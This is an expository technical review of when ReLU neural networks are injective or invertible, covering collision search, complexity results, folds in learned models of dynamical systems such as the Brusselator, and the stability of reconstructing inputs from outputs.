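For the same reason, certifying two balls separately does not certify their union. The one-input network f is injective on [−0.8, 0] and on [0, 0.8], but not on [−0.8, 0.8]. To certify the union, we must also search for collisions between an input in one ball and an input in the other. Alternatively, a single search can cover any region described by linear inequalities, such as the box of all greyscale images.

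### Networks that are invertible by construction

Instead of checking a network after training, designers can choose an architecture that is invertible whatever the training data. One approach splits the input into two parts, a and b, and outputs

(a, b + m(a)),

where m can be any network. The first part of the output is a itself, so we can compute m(a) and subtract it to recover b. Cui and colleagues cite NICE and real NVP among the architectures that use layers of this general kind. The Jacobian of the layer above is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is always 1.

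Invertible residual networks (i-ResNets) use layers of the form F(x) = x + g(x), where g changes by at most L < 1 times the change in its input. These layers passed the convex-region test, and *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) proves that the inverse of each layer magnifies an output error by a factor of at most 1/(1 − L).

There is no general formula for the inverse, but repeated substitution computes it. The iteration xₖ₊₁ = z − g(xₖ), starting from x₀ = z, converges to the input that produced the output z. Each step multiplies the error by at most L. If L = 0.5, twenty steps reduce the error by a factor of about a million, but if L = 0.9, the same reduction can take 132 steps. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 steps were usually enough for a small reconstruction error in practice.

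These designs guarantee invertibility on the whole input space, without a search over activation patterns. For i-ResNets, the guarantee also limits near-collisions, although the limit weakens with depth. Inverting ten layers with L = 0.9 can magnify an output error by a factor of up to 10¹⁰. Ten layers of F(x) = x − 0.9x reach this factor, because each layer divides its input by 10.

The guarantee also restricts what the network can compute, because training must keep L below 1 in every layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that such limits make networks less expressive. For example, the Jacobian determinant of an i-ResNet layer is always positive, so no stack of these layers can compute the reflection (x, y) ↦ (−x, y), even though it is invertible. An ordinary network can learn this map, and the search for collisions can then certify that the network is invertible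 on a chosen ball.

Cui and colleagues propose testing their method on i-ResNets, since a correct search should find no collision at any radius. They suggest asking for a certified radius of more than a million, but solver tolerance becomes a serious problem at that scale. If u is about a million, Gurobi's default tolerance allows an inactive neuron to output almost 10, so the solver could report a collision in a network that has none.

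## How hard is it to decide, and how large a network can be checked?

The search for collisions can determine whether any given ReLU network is injective on a ball, but it may take impractically long. This is partly because a proof of injectivity has to show that no two different inputs in the ball have the same output. A single collision is enough to disprove injectivity, and anyone can check it by running the network on both inputs.

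### Why short proofs of injectivity are unlikely in general

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. ("Short" and "quickly" mean bounded by a polynomial in the size of the question.) "Is this network injective?" is in coNP because a collision (two different inputs with the same output) proves that the answer is no.

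A question is coNP-complete if it belongs to coNP and is at least as hard as every other question in coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for such a question would imply P = NP, and short proofs for all its "yes" answers would imply NP = coNP, but most researchers expect neither equality to hold.

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete even for a single ReLU layer with no biases and at most two nonzero weights per neuron. The problem is just as hard on a ball around the origin, because a layer without biases is injective there only if it is injective everywhere.

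This result concerns the worst case, and some layers have short proofs of injectivity. For example, if a layer without biases contains n linearly independent weight vectors and their negatives, where n is the number of inputs, listing those vectors proves that the layer is injective.

### From a graph problem to a ReLU layer

The hardness proof starts from a problem about directed graphs, which consist of nodes joined by arrows. The problem is to decide whether we can remove a set of arrows that contains no directed cycle and leave the graph in separate parts. Froese, Grillo and Skutella show that this problem is NP-hard.

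A directed graph with N nodes becomes a layer with inputs x₁ to x_{N−1}, and x_N is set to 0. Each arrow from node i to node j becomes a neuron ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ).

- **Inactive neurons correspond to removed arrows.** A neuron is inactive when its arrow points from a lower value to a higher one, and such arrows cannot form a cycle. Conversely, for any set of arrows without a cycle, some input makes all their neurons inactive.
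- **Active neurons correspond to remaining arrows.** Each one reveals the difference between two values. If the remaining arrows connect every node to node N, whose value is 0, these differences determine the whole input. If they leave a group of nodes unconnected to node N, adding the same small number to every value in the group does not change the output.

The layer is therefore non-injective exactly when the graph problem has a solution.

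For example, the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 gives the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁). Removing the first two arrows isolates node 2. The corresponding inputs satisfy x₁ < x₂ < 0, where only the third neuron is active, so (−2, −1) and (−2, −1.5) both give (0, 0, 2). If the graph instead has arrows in both directions between nodes 1 and 2 and between nodes 2 and 3, disconnecting it always removes a cycle. The weight vectors of the corresponding layer form opposite pairs, so the layer is injective.

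The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the number of variables. If it holds, the reduction also implies that no algorithm can decide injectivity for every layer with n inputs and m neurons in time 2^o(n+m), where the exponent grows more slowly than n + m.

### A search for layers with few inputs

A layer with few inputs can be feasible to check even if it has many neurons. For a layer with n inputs and m neurons, checking every activation pattern could mean going through 2ᵐ of them, or roughly mⁿ when n is small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella give an algorithm whose running time is at most (n + 1)ⁿ times a polynomial in the size of the layer. It searches for an input where the spanning condition fails, meaning that the weight vectors of the neurons with non-negative preactivations do not span the input space.

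The search keeps a list of neurons that it assumes to be active, with linearly independent weight vectors. The list starts empty, and the current region contains the inputs that give all listed neurons non-negative preactivations. Each step works as follows:

1. If the list contains n neurons, their weight vectors span the input space, so the condition holds throughout the region and this branch ends.
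2. Otherwise, set aside every neuron whose weight vector lies in the span of the listed ones.
3. Use a linear program to look for an input in the region where all the other neurons are inactive. If there is one, the spanning condition fails there and the layer is not injective.
4. If there is none, choose at most n + 1 neurons such that at least one of them is active or exactly at its threshold at every input in the region. Create a branch for each and add that neuron to the list.

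Step 4 relies on Helly's theorem: if finitely many convex sets in n dimensions have no common point, then some n + 1 or fewer of them have no common point. Here, each set contains the inputs in the region where one particular neuron is inactive. Step 3 has shown that these sets have no common point, so some group of at most n + 1 neurons is never all inactive together on the region. Linear programming finds such a group in polynomial time.

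Each branching adds a linearly independent weight vector to the list, so the search is at most n levels deep. For the three vectors at 120 degrees with zero biases, no input makes every neuron inactive, so the search starts with three branches. In the branch for w₁ = (0, 1), the other two neurons are inactive at the input (0, 1), so the layer is not injective.

| Inputs n | Maximum number of branches, (n + 1)ⁿ |
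|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 7,776 |
| 10 | about 26 billion |
| 20 | about 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 784 | about 10²²⁷⁰ |

At one millisecond per branch, 26 billion branches would take about 300 days on one processor. Many searches should end sooner, because a search can stop at the first failure of the spanning condition. But for a layer that takes 784-pixel MNIST images, the bound doesn't guarantee that the search will finish in a practical amount of time.

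An early version of the paper set all biases to zero, based on the false converse stated by Puthawala and colleagues. The conference version includes the biases in its linear programs, so its test correctly classifies the pair ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x) as injective. Helly's theorem applies to any convex region, so adding the inequalities of a box to each linear program would test the layer for injectivity on that box.

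### Why a second hidden layer makes the problem harder

Deciding injectivity remains coNP-complete for deeper networks, because extra ReLU layers with identity weights leave the first layer's outputs unchanged. Froese, Grillo and Skutella left open whether a small number of inputs makes the problem manageable for deeper networks too.

For a single hidden layer, the running time is a function of n times a fixed power of the layer's size. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two or more hidden layers, the power must grow at least in proportion to n, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

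Their proof turns a question about positive outputs into one about injectivity. Let h be a network with a single output, and define

F(x, t) = (x, t − 2 ReLU(t) + 2 ReLU(t − h(x))).

The output of F includes x, so two inputs can collide only if they have the same x and different values of t. If h(x) ≤ 0, the last coordinate always increases with t, so there is no collision. If h(x) > 0, the last coordinate rises until t = 0, falls until t = h(x), and then rises again. It equals −h(x) at both t = −h(x) and t = h(x), so those two inputs collide. When h(x) = 1, the last coordinate is the one-input function f from earlier. So F is injective exactly when h is never positive.

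Checking for positive outputs is hard because a network can encode a clique problem. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The encoding gives each node a number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The network has one input per colour, and its output is the total height of narrow spikes. An input adds a spike of height up to 1 when it is close to the number of a node of its colour. Two inputs together add another when their sum is close to the sum of the numbers of two connected nodes of their colours.

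With three colours there are three possible node spikes and three edge spikes. Their total reaches 6 if a suitable clique exists and is at most 5 otherwise. Subtracting 5 gives a network h with a positive output exactly when the clique exists. This network has only three inputs, but each input can select any node of its colour. If F has collisions, some lie in a box whose size is known in advance, so the problem is still hard when restricted to a bounded region.

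If the numbers of inputs and hidden layers are fixed, the number of linear pieces grows at most polynomially with the width. With two inputs, a first layer of 32 neurons divides the plane into at most 529 parts, and a second layer of 32 divides each of those into at most 529, for a total of at most 279,841. Doubling both widths raises this limit to about 4.3 million. Keeping the widths at 32 but using ten inputs raises it to about 10¹⁶.

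Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists all the pieces. A collision search could then use linear programs to compare every pair of pieces, but 279,841 pieces already make about 39 billion pairs. A trained network may have far fewer pieces than the limit, but even counting them is hard. Stargalla et al. (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that this is NP-hard and #P-hard with just one hidden layer. (#P is a class of counting problems, such as counting all the solutions of a logic problem.)

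### Running times in practice

Cui and colleagues measured how long their mixed-integer search takes on randomly generated i-ResNets with one hidden layer. They varied the number of inputs, the number of hidden neurons and the radius of the ball, and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. The number of inputs affected the median running time more than the number of hidden neurons did. Since i-ResNets have no collisions, these are times for proving injectivity, not for finding a counterexample. Running times may differ for trained networks without the i-ResNet restrictions.

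The trained networks in their demonstrations were also small. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and two outputs, which requires at most 132 binary variables. They leave faster methods for larger networks and an extension to convolutional networks such as AlexNet to future work.

The difficulty depends on the size of the ball as well as the size of the network. If the ball is so small that no neuron can switch on or off within it, computing the rank of one matrix is enough to decide injectivity, even for a very large network. On a larger ball, more neurons can switch. Tjeng and colleagues were able to check robustness in networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs partly because small changes to an image leave most neurons' states fixed. Their result does not show that injectivity on large balls can be checked for networks of that size.

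A solver that reaches its time limit can still give a useful upper bound on p*, the greatest distance between colliding inputs. If the bound is 0.1, any two inputs in the ball more than 0.1 apart have different outputs, barring numerical error.

Methods developed for robustness might speed up the search. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses mixed-integer programs to find large balls that contain no adversarial examples. The paper tests this on power-flow regression and image classification, where approximating the region reduced the running time by a factor of up to 17. The search for the nearest adversarial example resembles the search for the nearest other input with the same output, but the paper does not apply it to injectivity. If each additional undecided neuron doubled the running time, a 17-fold speed-up would allow only about four more.

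### Approximating the preimage

Another approach is to approximate the preimage of a chosen set of outputs, which is the set of inputs that lead to them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing this preimage exactly is #P-hard. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) instead bounds the network above and below by affine functions on a box of inputs, which gives one set that contains the preimage and another inside it.

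The outer set could help rule out collisions with a known output. Take the one-input function f and the output f(0.4) = −0.4. On the interval from 0.5 to 1.2, the first neuron is inactive and the second is active. The third has a preactivation between −0.5 and 0.2, so its output is at most (2/7)(x − 0.5). This gives

f(x) ≤ −x + (4/7)(x − 0.5) = −(3/7)x − 2/7 ≤ −0.5.

So no input in that interval has the output −0.4, and we proved this without determining whether the third neuron was active. If the bound had been too loose, we could have split the interval and computed tighter bounds on each part.

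Proving injectivity for all outputs is harder. The bounds would have to show that f(x) − f(y) is nonzero whenever x ≠ y, but this difference approaches zero as x approaches y, so approximate bounds cannot exclude pairs that are very close together. A Jacobian test on small convex regions could cover those pairs, and the affine bounds would then only have to exclude the more distant ones.

An inner approximation cannot prove that no collision exists. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* illustrates its method with 95% coverage of the unsafe regions, which is useful for finding training examples, but a collision could lie in the remaining 5%. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) gives guarantees that hold with a chosen probability, and reports that methods based on sound outer approximations still have trouble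 scaling. All three papers address verification questions other than injectivity.

### Finding one collision in a large network

Showing that a large network is not injective can be much easier than proving that it is. If the network has fewer outputs than inputs, finding a collision requires only a null vector of the Jacobian, which is quick to compute even for a large image classifier.

If a ReLU network has as many outputs as inputs, and its Jacobian determinant is positive at one input and negative at another, the network is not injective on any open convex region containing both. There must be a fold or a collapsed piece between the two inputs, and repeatedly halving the segment between them usually finds one. With 784 inputs, each check requires only the determinant of a 784 × 784 matrix, but finding two inputs whose determinants have opposite signs may take many attempts.

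Finding no collision this way does not prove that the network is invertible. The double-winding map G has collisions but no sign changes, and random sampling can miss a fold that occupies very little space. In the clique construction, each input must fall within 1/8 of a node's number to contribute its spike, and the numbers can be spread over a range that grows as the cube of the number of nodes, so a random sample would almost never hit the right combination in a large graph, even if collisions exist.

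## What goes wrong when a learned model of a physical system is not invertible?

Researchers often train a network to predict the state of a physical system a fixed time τ ahead, then apply it repeatedly to forecast further. Suppose the system obeys dX/dt = f(X), where f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in X. Then only one solution passes through each state, so two different states cannot lead to the same state a time τ later. The exact time-τ map is therefore one-to-one wherever it exists. If f is also continuously differentiable, the map's Jacobian determinant is always positive, because it equals 1 at τ = 0 and never reaches zero.

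A collision in a network that imitates such a map is therefore an error. Either the network learned the map imperfectly, or its training data came from a numerical method with too long a time step. This holds only if the network receives the whole state. Two pendulums at different angles can reach the same angle a second later if their velocities differ, so a network that takes in and predicts only angles may correctly give them the same output.

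A model can be one-to-one and still not behave like a differential equation. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) gives the example x ↦ −x, which is one-to-one but reverses the order of points on a line. Solutions of a one-dimensional differential equation cannot cross, so their order never changes.

### How an Euler step gains a second preimage

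The forward Euler method advances a solution by assuming that its rate of change stays constant during each step. Cui and colleagues show how this creates collisions in the equation dX/dt = X² + bX + c, for which one step is

F(X) = X + τ(X² + bX + c).

F is quadratic, so an output can have two, one or no preimages. Its slope, 1 + τ(2X + b), is zero at X = −b/2 − 1/(2τ). Two preimages of the same output lie at equal distances on either side of this turning point, so X and −b − 1/τ − X have the same output. As τ shrinks, the second preimage moves towards minus infinity.

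For example, if b = 0 and c = −1, exact solutions that start below 1 converge to the equilibrium X = −1. The Euler step also maps −1 to itself, but it maps another state to −1 as well.

| Time step τ | Turning point | Other state that F sends to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −50 | −99 |
| 0.1 | −5 | −9 |
| 0.4 | −1.25 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | none, because the two preimages have merged |

With τ = 0.01, a user interested in states near −1 can ignore the false preimage at −99. With τ = 0.4, the false preimage is close enough to be mistaken for the true one. For τ between 0.5 and 1, states near the equilibrium alternate sides as they converge to it, which no exact solution does.

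The Euler step can also leave a state without a predecessor when the exact system has one. With τ = 0.1, F never produces an output below −2.6, so the state −3 has no preimage. But the exact solution that reaches −3 was at about −4.14 0.1 time units earlier.

### The Brusselator's Euler map

Cui and colleagues study the same problem in two dimensions with the Brusselator, a theoretical chemical reaction whose concentrations x and y can oscillate:

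dx/dt = a + x²y − (b + 1)x and dy/dt = bx − x²y.

With a = 1, the equilibrium is (1, b), and for b > 2 the exact solutions circle it on a closed loop. Adding the two equations of the Euler map with step τ gives x′ + y′ = x + y + τ(1 − x), where primes mark the new state. For a given new state, this determines y from x, and substituting it into the first equation leaves a cubic in x, so a state can have up to three predecessors.

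With b = 2.1 and τ = 0.15, for example, the equilibrium (1, 2.1) has three preimages: itself, (4.10, −0.53) and (−1.63, 4.33). A chemist could reject the last two because concentrations cannot be negative. This check does not always leave a single candidate. The same map sends both (4, 0.5) and (2.87, 1.46), whose concentrations are all positive, to (3.49, 0.56). Integrating the differential equations accurately backward from (3.49, 0.56) gives about (4.00, 0.46), which is close to the first candidate.

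The determinant of the Euler map is 1 + τ(2xy − x² − b − 1) + τ²x². Setting it to zero gives J0, the set of turning points, which here consists of two curves:

y = (1 − τ)x/2 − (1/τ − b − 1)/(2x), with one curve for x > 0 and one for x < 0.

The equilibrium lies between them, and its two extra preimages lie beyond them, one on each side. For b = 2, they recede as follows when the step shrinks:

| Time step τ | Where J0 crosses the positive x-axis | x-values of the two extra preimages of (1, 2) |
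|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.08 | −1.66 and 4.01 |
| 0.05 | 4.23 | −3.54 and 5.65 |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | −9.04 and 11.06 |

These distances grow roughly as 1/√τ, so moving J0 ten times further away requires a step τ about a hundred times smaller. In the quadratic example, a step ten times smaller is enough.

### What happens when the loop meets J0

The Euler map has its own attracting loop, which approximates the loop of the differential equations. Cui and colleagues find that, for low values of b, every point on this loop has three preimages, one on the loop and one on each of two separate closed curves. As b grows, the loop touches J0 and then crosses it, and the three sets of preimages mix. The predicted behaviour is then both inaccurate and physically impossible.

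Frouzakis and colleagues examine this kind of breakdown in more detail for another Euler map, which Edward Lorenz had studied in 1989. The map approximates the equations dx/dt = 0.36x − xy and dy/dt = −y + x². Solutions of these equations with x > 0 settle at the equilibrium (0.6, 0.36), but the long-term behaviour of the Euler map depends on the time step.

| Time step τ | Long-term behaviour of the Euler map |
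|---|---|
| below 1.389 | settles at the equilibrium |
| 1.55 | circles on a smooth loop |
| 1.775 | circles on a loop with sharp bends, which crosses J0 |
| 1.785 | follows a curve that intersects itself |
| 1.91 | is clearly chaotic |

At τ = 1.775, the map sends some points inside the loop to the outside, which a continuous solution could not do without crossing the loop. At τ = 1.785, because of the self-intersections, two different states on the attractor can have the same next state, so the past is ambiguous even for states the model visits repeatedly. Frouzakis and colleagues found that the loop breaks up before it develops cusps, although Lorenz had suggested it might survive until then.

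The first error in this sequence is the false oscillation that appears at τ = 1.389. Folding does not cause it, because at that τ the map is still invertible near the equilibrium, where its determinant is 1.

### The network trained on the Brusselator

Cui and colleagues trained ReLU networks to reproduce the Brusselator's Euler map. One network received x, y and b, and another received x, y and τ. Fixing the third input only adds a constant to each first-layer bias, which leaves an ordinary ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs.

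At b = 2.1, the network also has an attracting loop, but not every point on it has three preimages. Cui and colleagues divide the loop into four arcs. Points on two of them have three preimages each, one on the loop and two off it. For points on the other two, the search found only the preimage on the loop. Where the two kinds of arc meet, the two extra preimages merge on J0, as at any fold.

The network's collisions differ from the Euler map's. The Euler map's extra preimages of the loop lie beyond different branches of J0, while the network's form a pair that can disappear without affecting the preimage on the loop. This is probably because the network matches the Euler map where it has enough training data and extrapolates differently elsewhere.

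The network's J0 is made of straight segments, because a ReLU network's determinant can change sign only at the borders between linear pieces. Cui and colleagues used a numerical root solver and automatic differentiation to confirm that, around a point on the loop, the certified square for r extends just to J0 and the one for R extends just to the nearest extra preimage. For the network that took τ as an input, shorter time steps moved J0 further away, as they did for the Euler map.

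This experiment does not show whether a network learns collisions from exact data, because the Euler map that the network imitated itself has collisions. Another experiment by Cui and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They trained a network on 1,000 solutions of the Van der Pol equation, which describes another oscillator. Each solution lasted 0.2 time units, and the starting states filled the square from −3 to 3 in both coordinates. The network was one-to-one on the square from −3.082 to 3.082, which is slightly larger than the region covered by the data. At that size the square touched J0, so the network does fold, but only outside the region covered by the data.

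### Earlier and later work

The problem was known in the 1990s. Rico-Martinez, Kevrekidis and Adomaitis (1993), in *Noninvertibility in neural networks*, proposed searching a fitted model for states that could have come from more than one previous state, and using the result to bound the range in which the model's predictions are valid. Gicquel, Anderson and Kevrekidis (1998), in *Noninvertibility and resonance in discrete-time neural networks for time-series processing*, studied a two-dimensional oscillating example. They found that the network's predicted long-term behaviour depends crucially on how the attractor meets the critical curves, which correspond to J0 and its images.

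One response is to train a network to represent f itself and let a numerical solver advance the state. This model, called a neural ODE, is invertible if the solver follows the learned equation accurately, but a long time step can make it non-invertible. *ResNet After All?* (2020) trained neural ODEs on a synthetic classification task, and the computed trajectories crossed with a larger step but not with a small one. Crossing shows that the computed model no longer follows a differential equation, but it does not by itself prove that two inputs produce the same output.

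Another response is to use an architecture that is always invertible. *Pathologies of Neural Networks As Models of Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (2021) notes that this prevents collisions but can still give wrong bifurcations, which are changes in long-term behaviour as a parameter varies. For example, the equilibrium of the Brusselator's Euler map with τ = 0.15 becomes unstable at b = 1.85, although in the exact system it is stable until b = 2. The map is invertible near the equilibrium throughout this range, so an invertible network could reproduce the error exactly.

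A third option is to discourage folds during training, using the penalty on determinants from *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*. Applying it to only 1% of the linear pieces, chosen from those the data visited, made almost all determinants positive, with little effect on running time or accuracy. The penalty also sped up training on a ten-dimensional damped oscillator but made no significant difference on the chaotic Lorenz system. Inputs can still collide without a fold, as they do under the map G.

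### Forecasting well but recovering the wrong past

A model's forecasts can be accurate even though its past is ambiguous. Let Φ be the exact time-τ map and F a model in which two states p and q collide. Since F(p) = F(q), the triangle inequality gives

|F(p) − Φ(p)| + |F(q) − Φ(q)| ≥ |Φ(p) − Φ(q)|.

The model's forecast is therefore wrong by at least half of |Φ(p) − Φ(q)| at p or q. If that distance is large, testing forecasts at both states will reveal the error. But the test data may contain only one of them, for example if the other is an extra preimage far from the attractor.

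Many physical systems bring different states closer together, so a model can give two states the same output with only a small forecast error. Under dX/dt = −5X, states that are 1 apart are only about 0.0067 apart one time unit later. A model whose forecasts are never wrong by more than 0.0034 could therefore send both to the same output. The earlier state could then not be recovered from the model's output, even though it can be recovered from the later state using the exact equation.

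The ambiguity can multiply when a user goes back several steps. If every state has three predecessors, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories over ten steps. Some algorithms return only one of them. To step backwards, the algorithm in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* picks a candidate set of active neurons, inverts the matrix of that linear piece, and runs the result forwards to check it. If the check fails, the algorithm tries other pieces until a state passes. If the network is not invertible, that state may not be the true predecessor, and the check cannot detect the error because every preimage passes.

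A certified radius helps if the user has independent information about the past. If the previous state is known to lie less than the pseudo-invertibility radius R from a candidate, that candidate is the only one consistent with the model. A short time step often provides this information because it limits how far the system can have moved.

Recovering a past state from incomplete measurements can also be ambiguous. Cui and colleagues consider the Brusselator's Euler map when the time step and the old value of y are unknown, but the old value of x and both new values are known. In one example, the equations allow τ = 0.270 with y = 0.067, or τ = 0.130 with y = −0.478. Only the first is physically possible, because y is a concentration and cannot be negative. In each of their four examples, at most one solution has a positive time step and non-negative concentrations, so physical constraints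 can remove ambiguity that the equations leave.

Even an exactly invertible system can be hard to run backwards if small measurement errors correspond to large differences in the past. *DiffUNet^2* (2026) gives the example of diffusion and mixing, which make different earlier states similar over time, and argues that backward prediction may need to represent several plausible pasts. With a learned model, these may include false pasts created by folds in the model, as well as real ones that the measurements cannot distinguish. Checking each candidate with a more accurate solver or a shorter time step can help tell the false pasts from the real ones.

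## How well can an input be reconstructed from an output?

Running a learned model backwards is one case of a more general task, which is to find the input that produced a given output. Someone may also want the code behind a generated image, or the photograph behind the values in a classifier's hidden layer. Success depends on how many inputs share the output and on how strongly a small output error affects the answer. Suppose we observe the output 1, accurate to within 0.001, from each of three one-input networks:

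| Network | Inputs that fit the observation | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.4995 to 0.5005 | one preimage, stable inverse |
| 0.01x | 99.9 to 100.1 | one preimage, unstable inverse |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | −1.001 to −0.999, and 0.999 to 1.001 | two preimages |

A more accurate measurement of the output would narrow the range of possible inputs for 0.01x, but it would not help us tell 1 from −1 in the last network, which gives the same output for both.

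### How much an inverse magnifies errors

The inverse Lipschitz constant of a network f on a region is the smallest number K such that

|p − q| ≤ K |f(p) − f(q)| for all inputs p and q in the region.

Suppose any two inputs in the region are at most K times as far apart as their outputs. If two outputs are 0.001 apart, their inputs are then at most 0.001K apart. No finite K exists if the network has a collision in the region, meaning two different inputs with the same output.

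On a single linear piece, f(p) − f(q) = J(p − q), so K depends on how much the Jacobian J can shrink a vector. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks space along certain perpendicular directions. If σ is the smallest singular value, then |Jv| ≥ σ|v| for every v, with equality in the worst direction, so K = 1/σ on that piece. If σ = 0.01, an output error of 0.001 can produce an input error of 0.1. Output errors in other directions may produce much smaller input errors.

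The determinant is a poor guide to stability because its absolute value is the product of all the singular values. The map (x, y) ↦ (100x, 0.01y) has determinant 1, yet K = 100. With 784 inputs, the map x ↦ 0.9x has a determinant of about 10⁻³⁶, but K is about 1.11.

For a single ReLU layer, the active neurons give an explicit inverse. Let A be the matrix of their weight vectors, and let y and b be their outputs and biases. If the weight vectors span the input space, then

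x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(y − b).

Haider and colleagues derive reconstruction formulas of this kind, which are linear as long as the same neurons stay active. The smallest singular value of A determines how stable the reconstruction is.

Behrmann and colleagues point out that the smallest singular value can fall sharply when ReLU switches off a neuron. For example, three active neurons with weight vectors (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) give a smallest singular value of 1. Without the third neuron, the other two still determine the input, but their weight vectors are nearly parallel, so the smallest singular value drops to about 0.07. An error in the output can then become about 14 times larger in the reconstructed input.

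### Stable pieces do not ensure a stable whole

A network can have a stable inverse on every piece and an unstable one overall. The map x ↦ (|x|, 0.001x) has two pieces, and the singular value on each is slightly above 1. The map is injective, but the inputs −1 and 1 are 2 apart and their outputs are only 0.002 apart, so K is 1,000. Only the second output distinguishes these inputs, and an error of 0.001 in it can hide the difference.

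This cannot happen if the network maps n-dimensional space one-to-one onto itself. Every point on the segment between two outputs then has a preimage, and these preimages form a path from one input to the other. On each piece, the path is at most 1/σ times as long as the matching part of the segment, so K is the largest value of 1/σ over all pieces.

On a bounded region, the segment between two outputs may contain points that no input in the region maps to. For example, the map E(x, y) = (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) is injective on the rectangle with x between −0.1 and 0.1 and y between 0 and 6.28. Both of its singular values equal eˣ, so they stay between 0.90 and 1.11. But the image is a ring with a very narrow gap, and the segment between the outputs of (−0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 6.28) crosses that gap. The two inputs are 6.28 apart and their outputs only about 0.0029 apart, so K is more than 2,000.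 A ReLU network that interpolates E on a fine enough grid also has a large K despite singular values near 1.

A single ReLU layer is much more stable to invert when no further linear layer follows it. *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025) derives stability bounds for such layers that are optimal up to a constant factor. The midpoint argument for injectivity also shows why these layers are more stable. Let z be the midpoint of two inputs p and q in a convex region, and take a neuron whose preactivation at z is non-negative.

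- If neither is negative, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and their difference with them.
- If one is negative, the other is positive and at least as large in size. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, which removes at most half of the difference.

Either way, at least half of the difference remains, so the neurons active at z give |f(p) − f(q)| ≥ (σ/2)|p − q|, where σ is now the smallest singular value on any piece in the region. So K lies between 1/σ and 2/σ. K can exceed 1/σ. For the layer (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), σ is 1, but the inputs −1 and 1 have outputs only √2 apart, so K is at least √2.

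In numerical tests, Rausch (2024, *Refining the Inverse Lipschitz Constant for Injective ReLU Networks*) found that an earlier, looser bound by Puthawala and colleagues was too conservative.

### Singular values of image classifiers

Behrmann and colleagues measured singular values in two small convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images (3,072 numbers each). They computed the Jacobian from the image to each layer for 50 test images, then took the median of each singular value across the images.

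In the wider network, the largest singular value grew over the first five layers while the small ones shrank considerably, so the inverse became less stable with depth. ReLU itself contributed little in the two layers where values were compared before and after it. The proposed explanation is redundancy. In one example from the fourth layer, 5,120 neurons remained active, and some were still correlated with the ones that ReLU had switched off. ReLU had a stronger effect in the second layer of the thinner network, which had less redundancy.

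The number of nonzero singular values fell sharply at the sixth layer of the wider network, because this layer shrinks the image and ReLU removes further rows from its matrix. Changing the image along many directions no longer affected the layer's values, but the inverse was more stable along the remaining directions. The thinner network lost directions at its fifth layer, and its condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, also fell.

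Behrmann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and information loss. For example, the map (x, y) ↦ (x, 0.01y) has a condition number of 100. Deleting the second output lowers the condition number to 1, but only because y is completely lost. A low condition number can therefore indicate either a stable inverse or missing information, and we need the number of nonzero singular values to tell which.

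These measurements describe only the linear piece around each image, so they cannot detect two distant images whose values in a layer are nearly equal, as in the example (|x|, 0.001x).

### Exploding inverses in networks built to be invertible

A network whose architecture guarantees an exact inverse can still have one that fails when computed numerically. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) examine such networks in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*. They call the inverse exploding when the singular values of its Jacobian can become arbitrarily large.

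The additive layers described earlier map (a, b) to (a, b + m(a)). Affine layers also rescale b:

(a, b) ↦ (a, s(a)·b + t(a)), where s(a) is never zero.

Recovering b requires dividing by s(a), which magnifies errors when s(a) is small. In an example from Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, s is 0.1 and t is 0.123456789 in every layer, so each layer shrinks differences in b tenfold. After 16 layers, inversion can turn a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁷ into an error of 0.1. They prove that the inverse of an additive layer has a finite Lipschitz constant on the whole space if m is Lipschitz continuous. For affine layers whose scaling varies, they show that only local bounds exist.

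They then tested two image models that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10. Glow stacks coupling layers of this general kind, while Residual Flow uses layers of the form x + g(x) with a limit on how fast g can change. They passed images through each network and back again:

| Images | Glow: share with infinite error | Glow: mean error for the rest | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
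| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Three kinds of random noise | 100% | none left | 0.0019 to 0.017 |

Residual Flow never produced an infinite error, but Glow was more accurate on CIFAR-10. Testing only on familiar images would therefore have made Glow look better, even though it later broke down.

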